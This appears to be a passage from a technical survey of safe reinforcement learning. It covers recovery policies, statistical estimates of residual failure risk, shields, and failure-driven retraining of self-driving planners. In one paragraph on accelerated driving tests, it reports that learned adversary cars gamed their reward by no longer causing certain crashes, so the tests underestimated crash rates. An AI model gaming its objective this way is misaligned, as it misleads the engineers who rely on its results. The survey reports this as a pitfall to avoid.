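Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also list a fixed penalty alongside the other labels. If a simulator is available, engineers can also estimate what the rejected action would have done and train on that outcome. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* describes this option but does not test it. Training on the estimated outcome seems best for an agent that may later have to act without a recovery policy, because the agent learns why the action is dangerous.

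### Where recovery breaks down

When a violation occurs, it helps to know which policy was in control. If it was the task policy, the critic missed the danger. If recovery was already active, the handover came too late or the recovery policy acted badly. Thananjeyan and colleagues report this breakdown for both kinds of recovery policy:

| Task | Recorded steps | Violations among them | Share of later violations with recovery active: network | The same: planner |
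|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| da Vinci robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

On the da Vinci robot, the critic missed every violation. The cause was probably a lack of variety in the violations it was trained on, or the difficulty of judging distance from images, rather than too few examples, since more than a tenth of the recorded steps were violations. Data collected by a program that always steers into the nearest obstacle covers only some of the ways a task policy can fail.

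Li and colleagues collected more relevant failures in simulation by adding noise to the task policy they were about to train further. People steered a real robot arm into the kinds of failure they expected. Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. In three tasks with 50 training episodes each, their method reduced failures by an average of 73 per cent compared with the same training without recovery. Testers who have a map of the unsafe region can choose examples from each part of it, including failures that neither random noise nor a person is likely to produce.

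Shithil and Liu also have the recovery policy take over when the critic has too little evidence for its estimate. Along with the risk, their critic outputs three numbers, ν, α and β, which give its uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{epi} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here ν measures the evidence behind the estimate, while α and β describe how widely the training targets scatter. With α = 3, β = 1 and ν = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5, above the USB task's limit of 0.45. Doubling ν halves the uncertainty to 0.25, so the task policy keeps control. The uncertainty fell as the critic trained on more of the 200 trajectories from one failure region, as it should.

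In the USB task, this rule reduced unsafe events during three hours of training from 32 to 15 and raised the final success rate from 66 to 83 per cent. But with unfamiliar objects added and the cables rearranged, the critic missed 43 per cent of unsafe trajectories. Data from one arrangement of a workspace may therefore be of little use for detecting danger in another.

In Object Extraction, recovery was active in nearly all violations, so warnings came but did not prevent them. To find out why, engineers can start the recovery policy from states recorded one, two, five and ten steps before known failures and count how often it escapes. If it escapes from 60 per cent of the states two steps before a failure and 98 per cent of those five steps before, the agent should hand over to the recovery policy at least five steps ahead. If it seldom escapes even from ten steps away, an earlier warning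 is unlikely to be enough. The recovery policy then needs more training, unless failure is already unavoidable from those states.

A recovery policy starts from whatever state the task policy has reached, and its own training data may not cover that state. Shithil and Liu therefore used 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from the edge of failure, and kept the recovery policy close to the demonstrated actions. Li and colleagues found that a recovery policy trained on such demonstrations did better than planning with their learned model. In the football task, 879 episodes had a failure with the recovery policy, compared with 2,023 with planning.

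The uncertainty rule can make this problem worse because it hands control to the recovery policy where the critic has little data, and the recovery policy may have little data there too. The recovery policy also learned to reduce the same critic's risk estimates, which are least reliable there. Stopping or calling a person may be safer, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest asking a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. Engineers can also save the states where handovers occur and collect new recovery demonstrations from them, so that the training data keeps up with changes in the task policy.

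Control may switch back and forth between the two policies if the recovery policy moves the robot just far enough for the task policy to regain control and propose the same action again. Shithil and Liu report that this can happen early in training, near the edge of failure. In the one training run they plot, interventions became rarer as the task policy improved.

The method returns control as soon as the task policy's proposed action falls below the same limits that triggered the handover. A lower limit for returning control would make the recovery policy move further away first, but the task policy could still come back. The choice of label matters here because a task policy that learns only from executed actions can go through many loops without lowering its value estimate for the action that causes them. Engineers can start extra training episodes in the states where control switched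 repeatedly and penalize the rejected proposals, so that the task policy learns another way through.

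## Estimating the risk that remains

A repaired system will usually still fail sometimes, even with a shield or recovery policy. Engineers cannot estimate its failure rate in ordinary use from the number of crashes a fuzzer has caused, so they need other methods.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

The simplest estimate comes from a held-out test whose episodes begin as they would in ordinary use. If the system fails with probability $p$ in each episode, it gets through $N$ independent episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

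$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. To show that a system fails at most once in a million episodes, engineers need 3 million episodes without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. At ten seconds per simulated episode, 3 million episodes take almost a year on one processor, or about eight hours on a thousand.

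A system that only just meets the target will probably not pass such a test. If it fails once per million episodes on average, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million without a failure. A system ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance.

The episodes also have to be independent. If the danger depends mostly on the shape of the track, 10,000 drives on the same ten tracks are closer to ten independent tests than to 10,000.

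Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the formula above, showing this would take 300 million crash-free miles. The problem also arises in simulation, where they trained humanoid robots to stand without falling. The median robot fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall, more than the robot was trained on.

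### Testing where failure is likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by starting more of them where failure is likely, then correcting for this in the result. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in ordinary use, $q(x)$ its probability in the tests, and $f(x)$ the chance that the policy fails from it. The failure rate in ordinary use is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

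The second form is an average over the tests, with each failure weighted by $P(x)/q(x)$. Engineers can apply the same correction to extra training starts.

For example, a policy might fail 10 per cent of the time in a region that contains 0.1 per cent of ordinary starts, and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 per cent, and 1,000 ordinary tests would find no failure about 90 per cent of the time. If half the tests start in the region instead, about 50 of the 1,000 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01 per cent, which matches the overall failure rate.

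The best choice of $q$ makes the estimate vary as little as possible from one set of tests to another. Apart from a constant, the variance of a single test's contribution is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

and this is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Relative to its share of use, a start with a 4 per cent chance of failure should therefore get twice as many tests as one with a 1 per cent chance.

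### Predicting failures from earlier versions of the agent

Nobody knows $f$ in advance, and an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes supplies too few failures to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures from records of the agent's own training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The network's inputs are the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, where it applies, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. The method then works as follows:

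1. Draw a starting condition as in ordinary use.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the network's prediction for $f$. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent from the conditions that were kept. For each failure, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large number of ordinary starts.

Only step 3 needs the simulator, so rejecting thousands of easy starts takes almost no compute. The predictions can all be off by the same factor, such as ten times too high, because that factor cancels out in step 4.

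Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that must not hit the walls. To find a failure, they sampled random starts, 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The table gives the median number of tests needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence.

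| Task | Finding a failure: random | Finding a failure: with predictor | Estimating the rate: random | Estimating the rate: with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. The second speedup is smaller because an estimate has to account for every situation where the agent is likely to fail, not just the first one found.

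The estimates also helped choose which version of an agent to deploy. Among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 had no failures in random tests, so random testing could not rank them. The predictor-guided tests identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so engineers who retrain a policy several times should compare the versions instead of assuming that the last one is the safest.

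### When the predictor misses a region

Suppose the policy in the earlier example has a second unsafe region, which contains 1 per cent of ordinary starts and has a failure rate of 2 per cent. This adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk, so the true total is 0.03 per cent. The predictor wrongly rates the region as safe, and only one test in 100,000 starts there.

In 1,000 tests, the engineers will almost certainly see no failures from the missed region. They will see about 50 from the other region and report a risk of 0.01 per cent with a narrow margin of error, although the true risk is three times as high. About once in 5,000 repetitions of the experiment, a test will fail in the missed region. That failure has a weight of 0.01/0.00001, or 1,000, and pushes the estimated risk above 100 per cent. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all repetitions is exactly right, but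 any single estimate is almost certain to be too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give reasons it may be limited. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk. For the humanoid, they also used a type of network that gives higher predictions for unfamiliar starts. Their estimates agreed with failure rates measured in 5 million random car tests and 20 million humanoid tests, so the predictor can't have missed much there. Nobody could run that many tests on a real robot.

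The predictor also relies on the final agent failing in much the same way as earlier versions. This may not be true after a targeted repair, which removes the failures seen in the old records and can cause new ones elsewhere, as it did in BipedalWalker.

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, but it doesn't help when the random tests find no failures. Reporting both results would be safer. If 2,000 random tests find no failures, they give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate, which holds even if the predictor is wrong.

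### Accelerated driving tests

In traffic, the danger also depends on what other drivers do during the episode. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to test a self-driving car. These cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, more often than a real driver would. The weight of a crash is the product of the probability ratios at every step:

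$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other cars do. If real drivers cut in 1 time in 10,000 in some situation, and the other cars in the test cut in 1 time in 10, a crash that follows a cut-in counts as about a thousandth of a crash.

Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to cause crashes with a self-driving car. Most moments in traffic are not dangerous, and the simulated cars could learn nothing about causing crashes from them, so the researchers left these moments out of the training data. In their basic experiment, on 400 metres of a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78 per cent of the time steps. The self-driving car crashed about once in 6 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and once in about 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating its crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30 per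 cent took 91,000 drives with the trained traffic, instead of 190 million without it.

Crashes became about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100. The trained traffic required about 290 crashes to reach the same precision that ordinary traffic reaches with about 30, because its crashes have unequal weights and a few with large weights can dominate the average.

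Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. These crash rates depend on several assumptions:

- The traffic model has to match real drivers. Feng and colleagues built their main model from recordings of real driving, but used a simplified one on the tracks to shorten the tests.
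- The tests vary the road layout and the other vehicles, but not conditions such as the weather.
- The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests could not reveal a failure to see another vehicle.
- Every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic has to remain possible in the trained traffic.

The last assumption failed in an alternative version of the training, in which the simulated cars learned only from traffic they had generated themselves. The reward penalized crashes according to their weights, so the cars could improve their score by no longer causing certain crashes, and the tests then underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy that makes a dangerous move 1 per cent of the time.

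The same traffic gave an accurate crash rate for a second self-driving system, without further training and with about 1,000 times fewer tests than usual. The weights depend on the traffic, not the car under test, so engineers can reuse such a test after retraining a policy. They may need more drives if the new policy crashes in different situations.

### Adding up the risk by region

A map of the unsafe region lets engineers estimate the risk of each part separately. If part $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of ordinary starts and has a failure rate $p_i$, the total risk is $\sum_i w_i p_i$. The shares have to come from records of actual use, not from a violation rate like the one Mazouni and colleagues describe.

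In the following example, engineers have repaired a known unsafe region. A verifier has proved that most other starting states are safe, and only random tests have covered the rest.

| Region | Share of use | Failure rate before repair | Failure rate after repair | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe region | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.200% | 0.020% |
| Verified region | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
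| Remainder | 8% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.208% | 0.028% |

The repair removes nearly 90 per cent of the risk. Repairing the known region perfectly would remove another 0.020 points, and any risk left would then come from outside that region. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total risk after repair |
|---|---|
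| None | 0.028% |
| The known region still fails 2% of the time | 0.048% |
| The known region has 4% of use and the verified region 88% | 0.048% |
| The remainder has 20% of use and the verified region 78% | 0.040% |
| The remainder fails 1% of the time | 0.100% |
| The verified region fails 0.1% of the time | 0.118% |

The largest increase comes from the verified region, which looked safest. It has 90 per cent of use, so even a small error in the verifier's model matters more than the whole known region. The estimate of zero for the verified region is also justified only if the verifier proved that failure is impossible. Pranger and colleagues used a threshold of 95 per cent for the drone. If the region were verified at that threshold, it could add up to 4.5 percentage points to the total, and engineers should use the pessimistic estimate for each state instead of zero. States that were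 marked safe only because others in their cluster passed belong in the remainder.

The figures for the verified region and the remainder also have to come from the repaired policy. If engineers reuse the figures from before the repair, the total will leave out every regression fault. In this example, an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the verified region's failure rate would cancel the benefit of the repair.

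The total of 0.028 per cent also mixes an estimate with an upper bound. The 1 per cent for the known region might be an estimate from 10 failures in 1,000 tests, while the 0.1 per cent for the remainder is a bound from a run of tests without a failure. If each region has its own 95 per cent bound, the chance that both hold may be only 90 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in the total, each bound must have 97.5 per cent confidence. The bound for the known region is then about 1.8 per cent, and keeping the remainder's bound at 0.1 per cent takes about 3,700 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. With 95 per cent confidence, the total risk is then at most about 0.045 per cent, provided the shares of use and the proof are right. The shares are also uncertain. If 20 of 1,000 recorded episodes began in the known region, its true share could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

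Splitting the tests by region is still worthwhile. It takes about 4,700 tests here, while ordinary testing would need about 6,700 tests without a failure to support the same claim. Even if failures never occurred elsewhere, the known region would cause at least one failure in about three out of four runs of 6,700 tests.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

The remainder may contain kinds of failure that no test has found. Böhme adapted a method from ecology for this problem in *STADS* (2018), whose full title describes software testing as species discovery. An ecologist who keeps catching species for the first time can expect to find more. The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number:

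$$\text{chance that the next test shows something new} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, imagine that each test in turn had been the last. It would have revealed something new only if no other test had shown the same kind, and there are $f_1$ such tests.

Böhme's main example is a fuzzer testing a program that reads images, where each path through the code counts as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. No input had crashed the program. A new kind of crash would also take a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of crash.

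The number of failure types seen only once in testing can be used to estimate the chance of meeting a new type. If 10,000 random tests of a walking robot produce 12 kinds of fall, and 4 of these occur only once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 4 in 10,000. If engineers then fixed all 12 kinds without side effects, about 0.04 per cent of tests would still fail. Real repairs do have side effects, so the repaired policy still needs to be tested.

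The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the falls. In BipedalWalker, the falls found by random testing formed many more groups when sorted by movement than by starting conditions. The estimate is far too high if the groups are so narrow that nearly every fall is unique, and zero if they are so broad that no group contains only one fall.

Episodes that pass through many kinds of state can also make the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program whose 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such block, which in this example is three out of 100, or 3 per cent. On eight real programs, their method's median error was about a fifth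 of the standard estimator's. Anyone who treats the states a robot visits as species should count episodes in the same way.

All this assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. Most fuzzers break this assumption because they keep promising inputs and create new ones from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and find that it makes standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop testing even though reaching the acceptable risk would take a search orders of magnitude longer.

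Corrections for adaptive bias are still unreliable. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. The other two, including Lee and Böhme's own, were on average about 30 to 70 times too high, which is the safer direction. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach.

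If a tester like MDPFuzz keeps mutating failures from one block, every kind of failure there soon occurs several times and the estimate falls towards zero, even though other blocks remain undiscovered. Even without this bias, the estimate applies only to the tester that produced the data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed, as long as the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer. The estimate does not carry over to a robot's ordinary use, where situations follow a different distribution.

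When engineers can test a policy at random, the 3/N bound is simpler and often tighter. If the 63.6 million inputs in Böhme's example had been independent, seeing no crashes would have bounded the crash rate at about 5 in 100 million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. Discovery rates are more useful for deciding whether a search is still finding new behaviour and is worth continuing.

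### Why training cases cannot certify the result

Uesato and colleagues also saw a policy learn its training cases without becoming safe elsewhere. When they reran their five humanoids from every start that had led to a fall during training, one no longer fell from any of these starts but still fell from others.

Tests can lose their value even if nobody trains on them. Suppose engineers make 20 repaired versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent. They run each version on 300 tests and keep one that passes them all. A single version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 64 per cent. The engineers would then wrongly conclude from the 3/N bound that the chosen version probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

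The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on fresh cases. Alternatively, the engineers can require each version to pass about 600 tests without a failure, which keeps the chance of a false claim below 5 per cent over all 20 attempts. This works only if they don't use the failed cases to train the next version.

The same problem arises when engineers use data to decide where a shield will allow the agent to go. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build a shield around a set of states Ω in which the agent can remain. From every state in Ω, some choice of actions has to satisfy

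$$\Pr(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N \text{ all lie in } \Omega) \geq 1-\epsilon$$

They estimate this probability from recorded transitions and subtract a margin that is larger where there is less data. An action with an estimated safety of 99 per cent meets a 95 per cent requirement if the margin is 1 point, but not if it is 6 points.

The statistical guarantee holds for a set chosen before anyone looked at the data. The algorithm, however, tries one set after another until it finds one that passes, so the result may owe its success to chance errors in that data. Hashimoto and colleagues solve this by using separate data to grow the set and to certify it:

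1. The agent trains under the current shield, and the program records its transitions.
2. The program starts with all the permitted states and removes those from which the agent cannot stay in the set with enough certainty. It repeats this until nothing changes.
3. A separate run collects new transitions, with fresh starts, new random numbers and a fixed rule for choosing actions.
4. The program checks the finished set once against the new data. If the set passes, the new shield uses it, along with the safe actions calculated from the new data. Otherwise, the old shield stays.

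The new data must not influence the agent's training or the search for the set. Each new candidate also needs its own certification data. Even then, the chances of error add up over repeated updates. If the engineers certify ten shields with 95 per cent confidence each, they can guarantee only 50 per cent confidence that all ten are right.

In a version of Mountain Car with limits on position and speed, Hashimoto and colleagues used DQN to train 30 agents with the shield and 30 without. All 30 shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training, compared with 9 of the unshielded agents. With the shield, the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, the safety results were the same, but the shield reduced the number that reached the goal from 23 to 20.

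Thirty safe runs out of 30 are still compatible with violations in almost 10 per cent of runs, by the 3/N rule. The experiments set the margin with a hand-tuned parameter instead of the theoretical confidence level, so they don't test the guarantee. The guarantee requires features that accurately describe the environment's transitions. The method needs an initial safe set, and it is practical only for small problems because it divides the state space into a grid.

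### What a shield adds

A shield changes how the system behaves, so the failure rate of the policy alone no longer applies. Engineers should test the policy and the shield together on the computer they will use in practice, because the shield may miss a deadline there. If the shield is unavailable in 1 per cent of episodes and the policy alone fails in 2 per cent of those, this adds 0.02 percentage points to the total failure rate, as much as the repaired region in the earlier example.

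The shield's risk limit usually applies to single decisions. The risk over a whole episode can be much higher, so the limit is not an estimate of residual risk.

Errors in the model add up over an episode too. Suppose the next state in the model differs from the one in the real environment with probability $d$ at each step. Over $h$ steps, the two differ at some point with a probability of at most $h \times d$, so the real risk can exceed the calculated risk by up to that amount. If the calculated risk with a shield is 1 per cent over 100 steps and $d$ is 0.1 per cent, the real risk could be as high as 11 per cent. This is the worst case, in which every difference leads to a failure, and ruling it out requires evidence beyond the shield's calculation, such as held-out tests in the real environment.

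Those test results apply only to the conditions in which the tests took place. If the share of use in each region changes but nothing else does, engineers can update the estimate without new tests. At a site where the known region from the earlier example accounts for 10 per cent of use and the verified region for 82 per cent, the total rises from 0.028 to 0.108 per cent. If the floor is more slippery or the camera is different, they need new tests in every region, including the verified one.

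## Failure-driven retraining in automated driving

Driving can go wrong in far more ways than a gridworld task, so it is a demanding test of whether engineers can find a policy's failures and retrain it to be safer in new situations. Most published experiments use simulators. On real roads, safety recalls show whether a company's fix lasted, but little about how the company trained its software.

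### Searching for near misses

Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, trained a policy for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Four numbers define each scenario: the starting speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and the speed that the car in front is heading for. The method works as follows:

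1. Train the policy for 300,000 steps on random scenarios.
2. Run 8,192 simulations with a search method that looks for a short time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Store these scenarios in a library.
3. Train for another 300,000 steps, with half the episodes from random scenarios and half from the library. Scenarios from recent searches get more weight.
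4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy has had three rounds of retraining.

Collisions in random scenarios fell after each round. Dagdanov and colleagues then tested the final policies on 1,000 new scenarios with a time to collision below five seconds. They give no result for the original policy on these, only a comparison of search methods:

| Search method used for retraining | Crashes in 1,000 risky scenarios |
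|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimization | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

The last method searches for dangerous scenarios in stages, each time discarding the safest scenarios and searching among the rest. The policy retrained on random samples, a rough control for extra training, crashed almost seven times as often as the policy retrained with this method. But the test scenarios came from the last three search methods in the table, so the policies retrained with those methods had been trained on similar cases.

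A simple rule-based driver, which sets its acceleration with a formula published in 2000, did not crash in any of the 1,000 scenarios. Every crash was therefore avoidable, and even the best retrained policy was less safe than the rule-based driver.

### Training against hostile traffic

Feng and colleagues used dangerous traffic to measure a car's crash rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used it for training. They took 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, trained on 400 and kept 100 for testing. In each training episode, a program rewrites the path of one other car so that it is likely to hit the agent. A traffic-prediction model suggests 32 paths, and the program picks the path $y$ with the highest score:

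$$\text{score}(y) = P(y)\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(e_j)\,c(y,e_j)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that a real driver would take the path, and $e_1$ to $e_5$ are the agent's last five paths through the scene, with probabilities $P(e_j)$. The factor $c$ is 0 if the two paths don't collide, close to 1 if they collide early, and lower if they collide late. Suppose the agent's five paths are equally likely and all collisions are early. The score is then about 0.04 for a path that has a probability of 20 per cent and collides with one of the five, and about 0.01 for a path that has a probability of 1 per cent and collides with all five. The program picks the first path, so the attacks stay fairly realistic. They also change as the agent learns, because its recent paths change.

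*CAT*'s main successor, *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), addresses two weaknesses. Some attacks are impossible to escape, so the new method has a rule-based expert drive through the generated scenes and retrains the generator to prefer those the expert survives. This reduced the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20. A second network predicts the agent's chance of success in each scene, and training chooses scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure, so a scene with a 20 per cent chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90 per cent chance.

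Both studies trained their driving agents by reinforcement learning and tested them on scenes not used in training. The baseline in each study is a separate agent trained only on recorded traffic.

| Study | Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| | Attacks written in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% |
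| | Attacks that follow hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| | *CAT* | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| *From Attacks to Curricula* | Recorded | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| | *CAT* | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| | Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| | Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Results on recorded traffic show that training against attacks can also help in ordinary scenes. The *CAT* agent completed 72.5 per cent of its route, close to the baseline's 72.9 per cent, so the training did not simply make it overcautious. The agent trained on rule-based attacks completed only 62.4 per cent.

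*CAT*'s advantage shrank when other researchers repeated the comparison. In recorded traffic it fell from 6.5 percentage points to 2.7, and in hostile traffic from 15.2 to 4.5. The two comparisons used different scenes, so the smaller advantage does not prove the first result wrong, but the later figures are probably a better guide to what another team can expect.

In the newer study, removing unsolvable attacks lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by 1.2 percentage points, and choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered it by a further 3.0. In hostile traffic, the first change lowered the crash rate by 2.5 points and the second by a further 1.9. Crash rates varied by similar amounts between training runs, so it is unclear which change helped more. Only about 4 per cent of the original attacks were unsolvable for the expert, but the true share of unavoidable crashes may be higher because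 the expert, unlike a real driver, knew exactly where every other car would go.

Another weakness of the hostile tests is that the same program attacked the *CAT* agent in training and in the test. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested each agent against the other agents' attack programs as well as its own. The *CAT* agent had the fewest collisions against *CAT*'s attacks but did considerably worse against unfamiliar ones. Like the repaired walkers, a driver can become good at handling one tester's attacks without becoming as good at handling others. An agent trained on attacks of varying intensity came a close second against *CAT*'s attacks, and its performance dropped less against the other attacks.

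### Planners that learn from camera images

Newer studies use planners that work from camera images and have mostly learned by imitating recorded drivers. Their retraining is usually not reinforcement learning, but the loop is the same. Two studies tested retrained planners on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that reconstructs real streets so that testers can add dangerous vehicles:

| Study | Planner | Collisions before | Collisions after |
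|---|---|---|---|
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) | SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| *CriticalScenes* (2026) | SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| | UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's starting rate is 28.0 per cent in one study and 52.7 per cent in the other. The test conditions must have differed, so only comparisons within a study are very informative.

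The first study shows that it helps to target a planner's own weaknesses. Training on dangerous scenes that were not designed for a particular planner reduced SparseDrive's collision rate to 19.1 per cent but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8 per cent, slightly higher than before. Training on the targeted scenes did not change SparseDrive's collision rate in ordinary driving.

*CriticalScenes* tested planners in a different simulated environment from the one that supplied its training scenes. As a control, it gave SparseDrive 27 basic trajectories to choose from instead of 18. This change alone raised the collision rate to 57.0 per cent, so the improvement to 28.2 per cent came from the training. UniAD hardly improved, even though its planned paths had become much closer to those of the recorded drivers. Comparing paths without letting the planner drive can miss important failures, because small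 errors add up once the planner controls the car.

*LaWanle* (2026) reports that fine-tuning driving models on examples of recovery after a car was pushed off course did not teach them to recover from their own mistakes. The fine-tuned models recovered from 22 or 23 of 27 artificial pushes, compared with 14 for the control. On 57 turns that they drove by themselves, they did no better overall than the control, and they left the road on 6 to 11 turns, compared with one.

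One response is to collect failures from the policy itself and repeat the search after every change. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) pairs dangerous situations that the policy caused with expert demonstrations, but the policy still fails in entirely new scenarios with unfamiliar objects. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the model on constructed scenarios after each round of training and uses the updated map of failures to generate the next batch of data.

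### Choosing hard scenes from the logs

Engineers can look for difficult scenes in recordings instead of inventing dangerous ones. Waymo's fleet collects far more driving than a planner needs, and most of it is easy. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) estimated that the Waymo car was the only moving road user in about half of their recordings.

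They trained a network to predict a scene's difficulty from collisions and near misses that earlier planners had in simulation. It then scored more than 5 million ten-second recordings and sorted them into ten groups. Bronstein and colleagues trained a new planner by imitation on different selections and tested it on 20,000 later scenes drawn at random:

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress along the route |
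|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth of the data, with a gradual shift to hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on the hardest tenth gave few collisions overall, but in easy scenes the planner only matched the baseline or did worse, and it was especially likely to leave its route or the road. The gradual shift avoided most of this harm. Training started with equal shares of every difficulty level and then moved towards the hard scenes, so the planner saw plenty of ordinary driving first.

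*Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation* (2024) found a similar problem with generated scenes. A planner trained directly on generated copies of its failures did very well on them but got worse at cases it had handled before, so the researchers combined the new scenes with other training data. They had also picked the failures from the validation set, so that set could no longer serve as a held-out test.

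A good way to check whether retraining has made ordinary driving worse is to test the planner on ordinary scenes that closely resemble the dangerous ones. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does this with 559 of the original recordings from which its critical scenarios were made. It compares a planner retrained with critical scenarios to one given more of its old training data. The first planner covered about 1 per cent less of the recorded driver's distance and braked hard about as often, so retraining with critical scenarios made ordinary driving only slightly worse.

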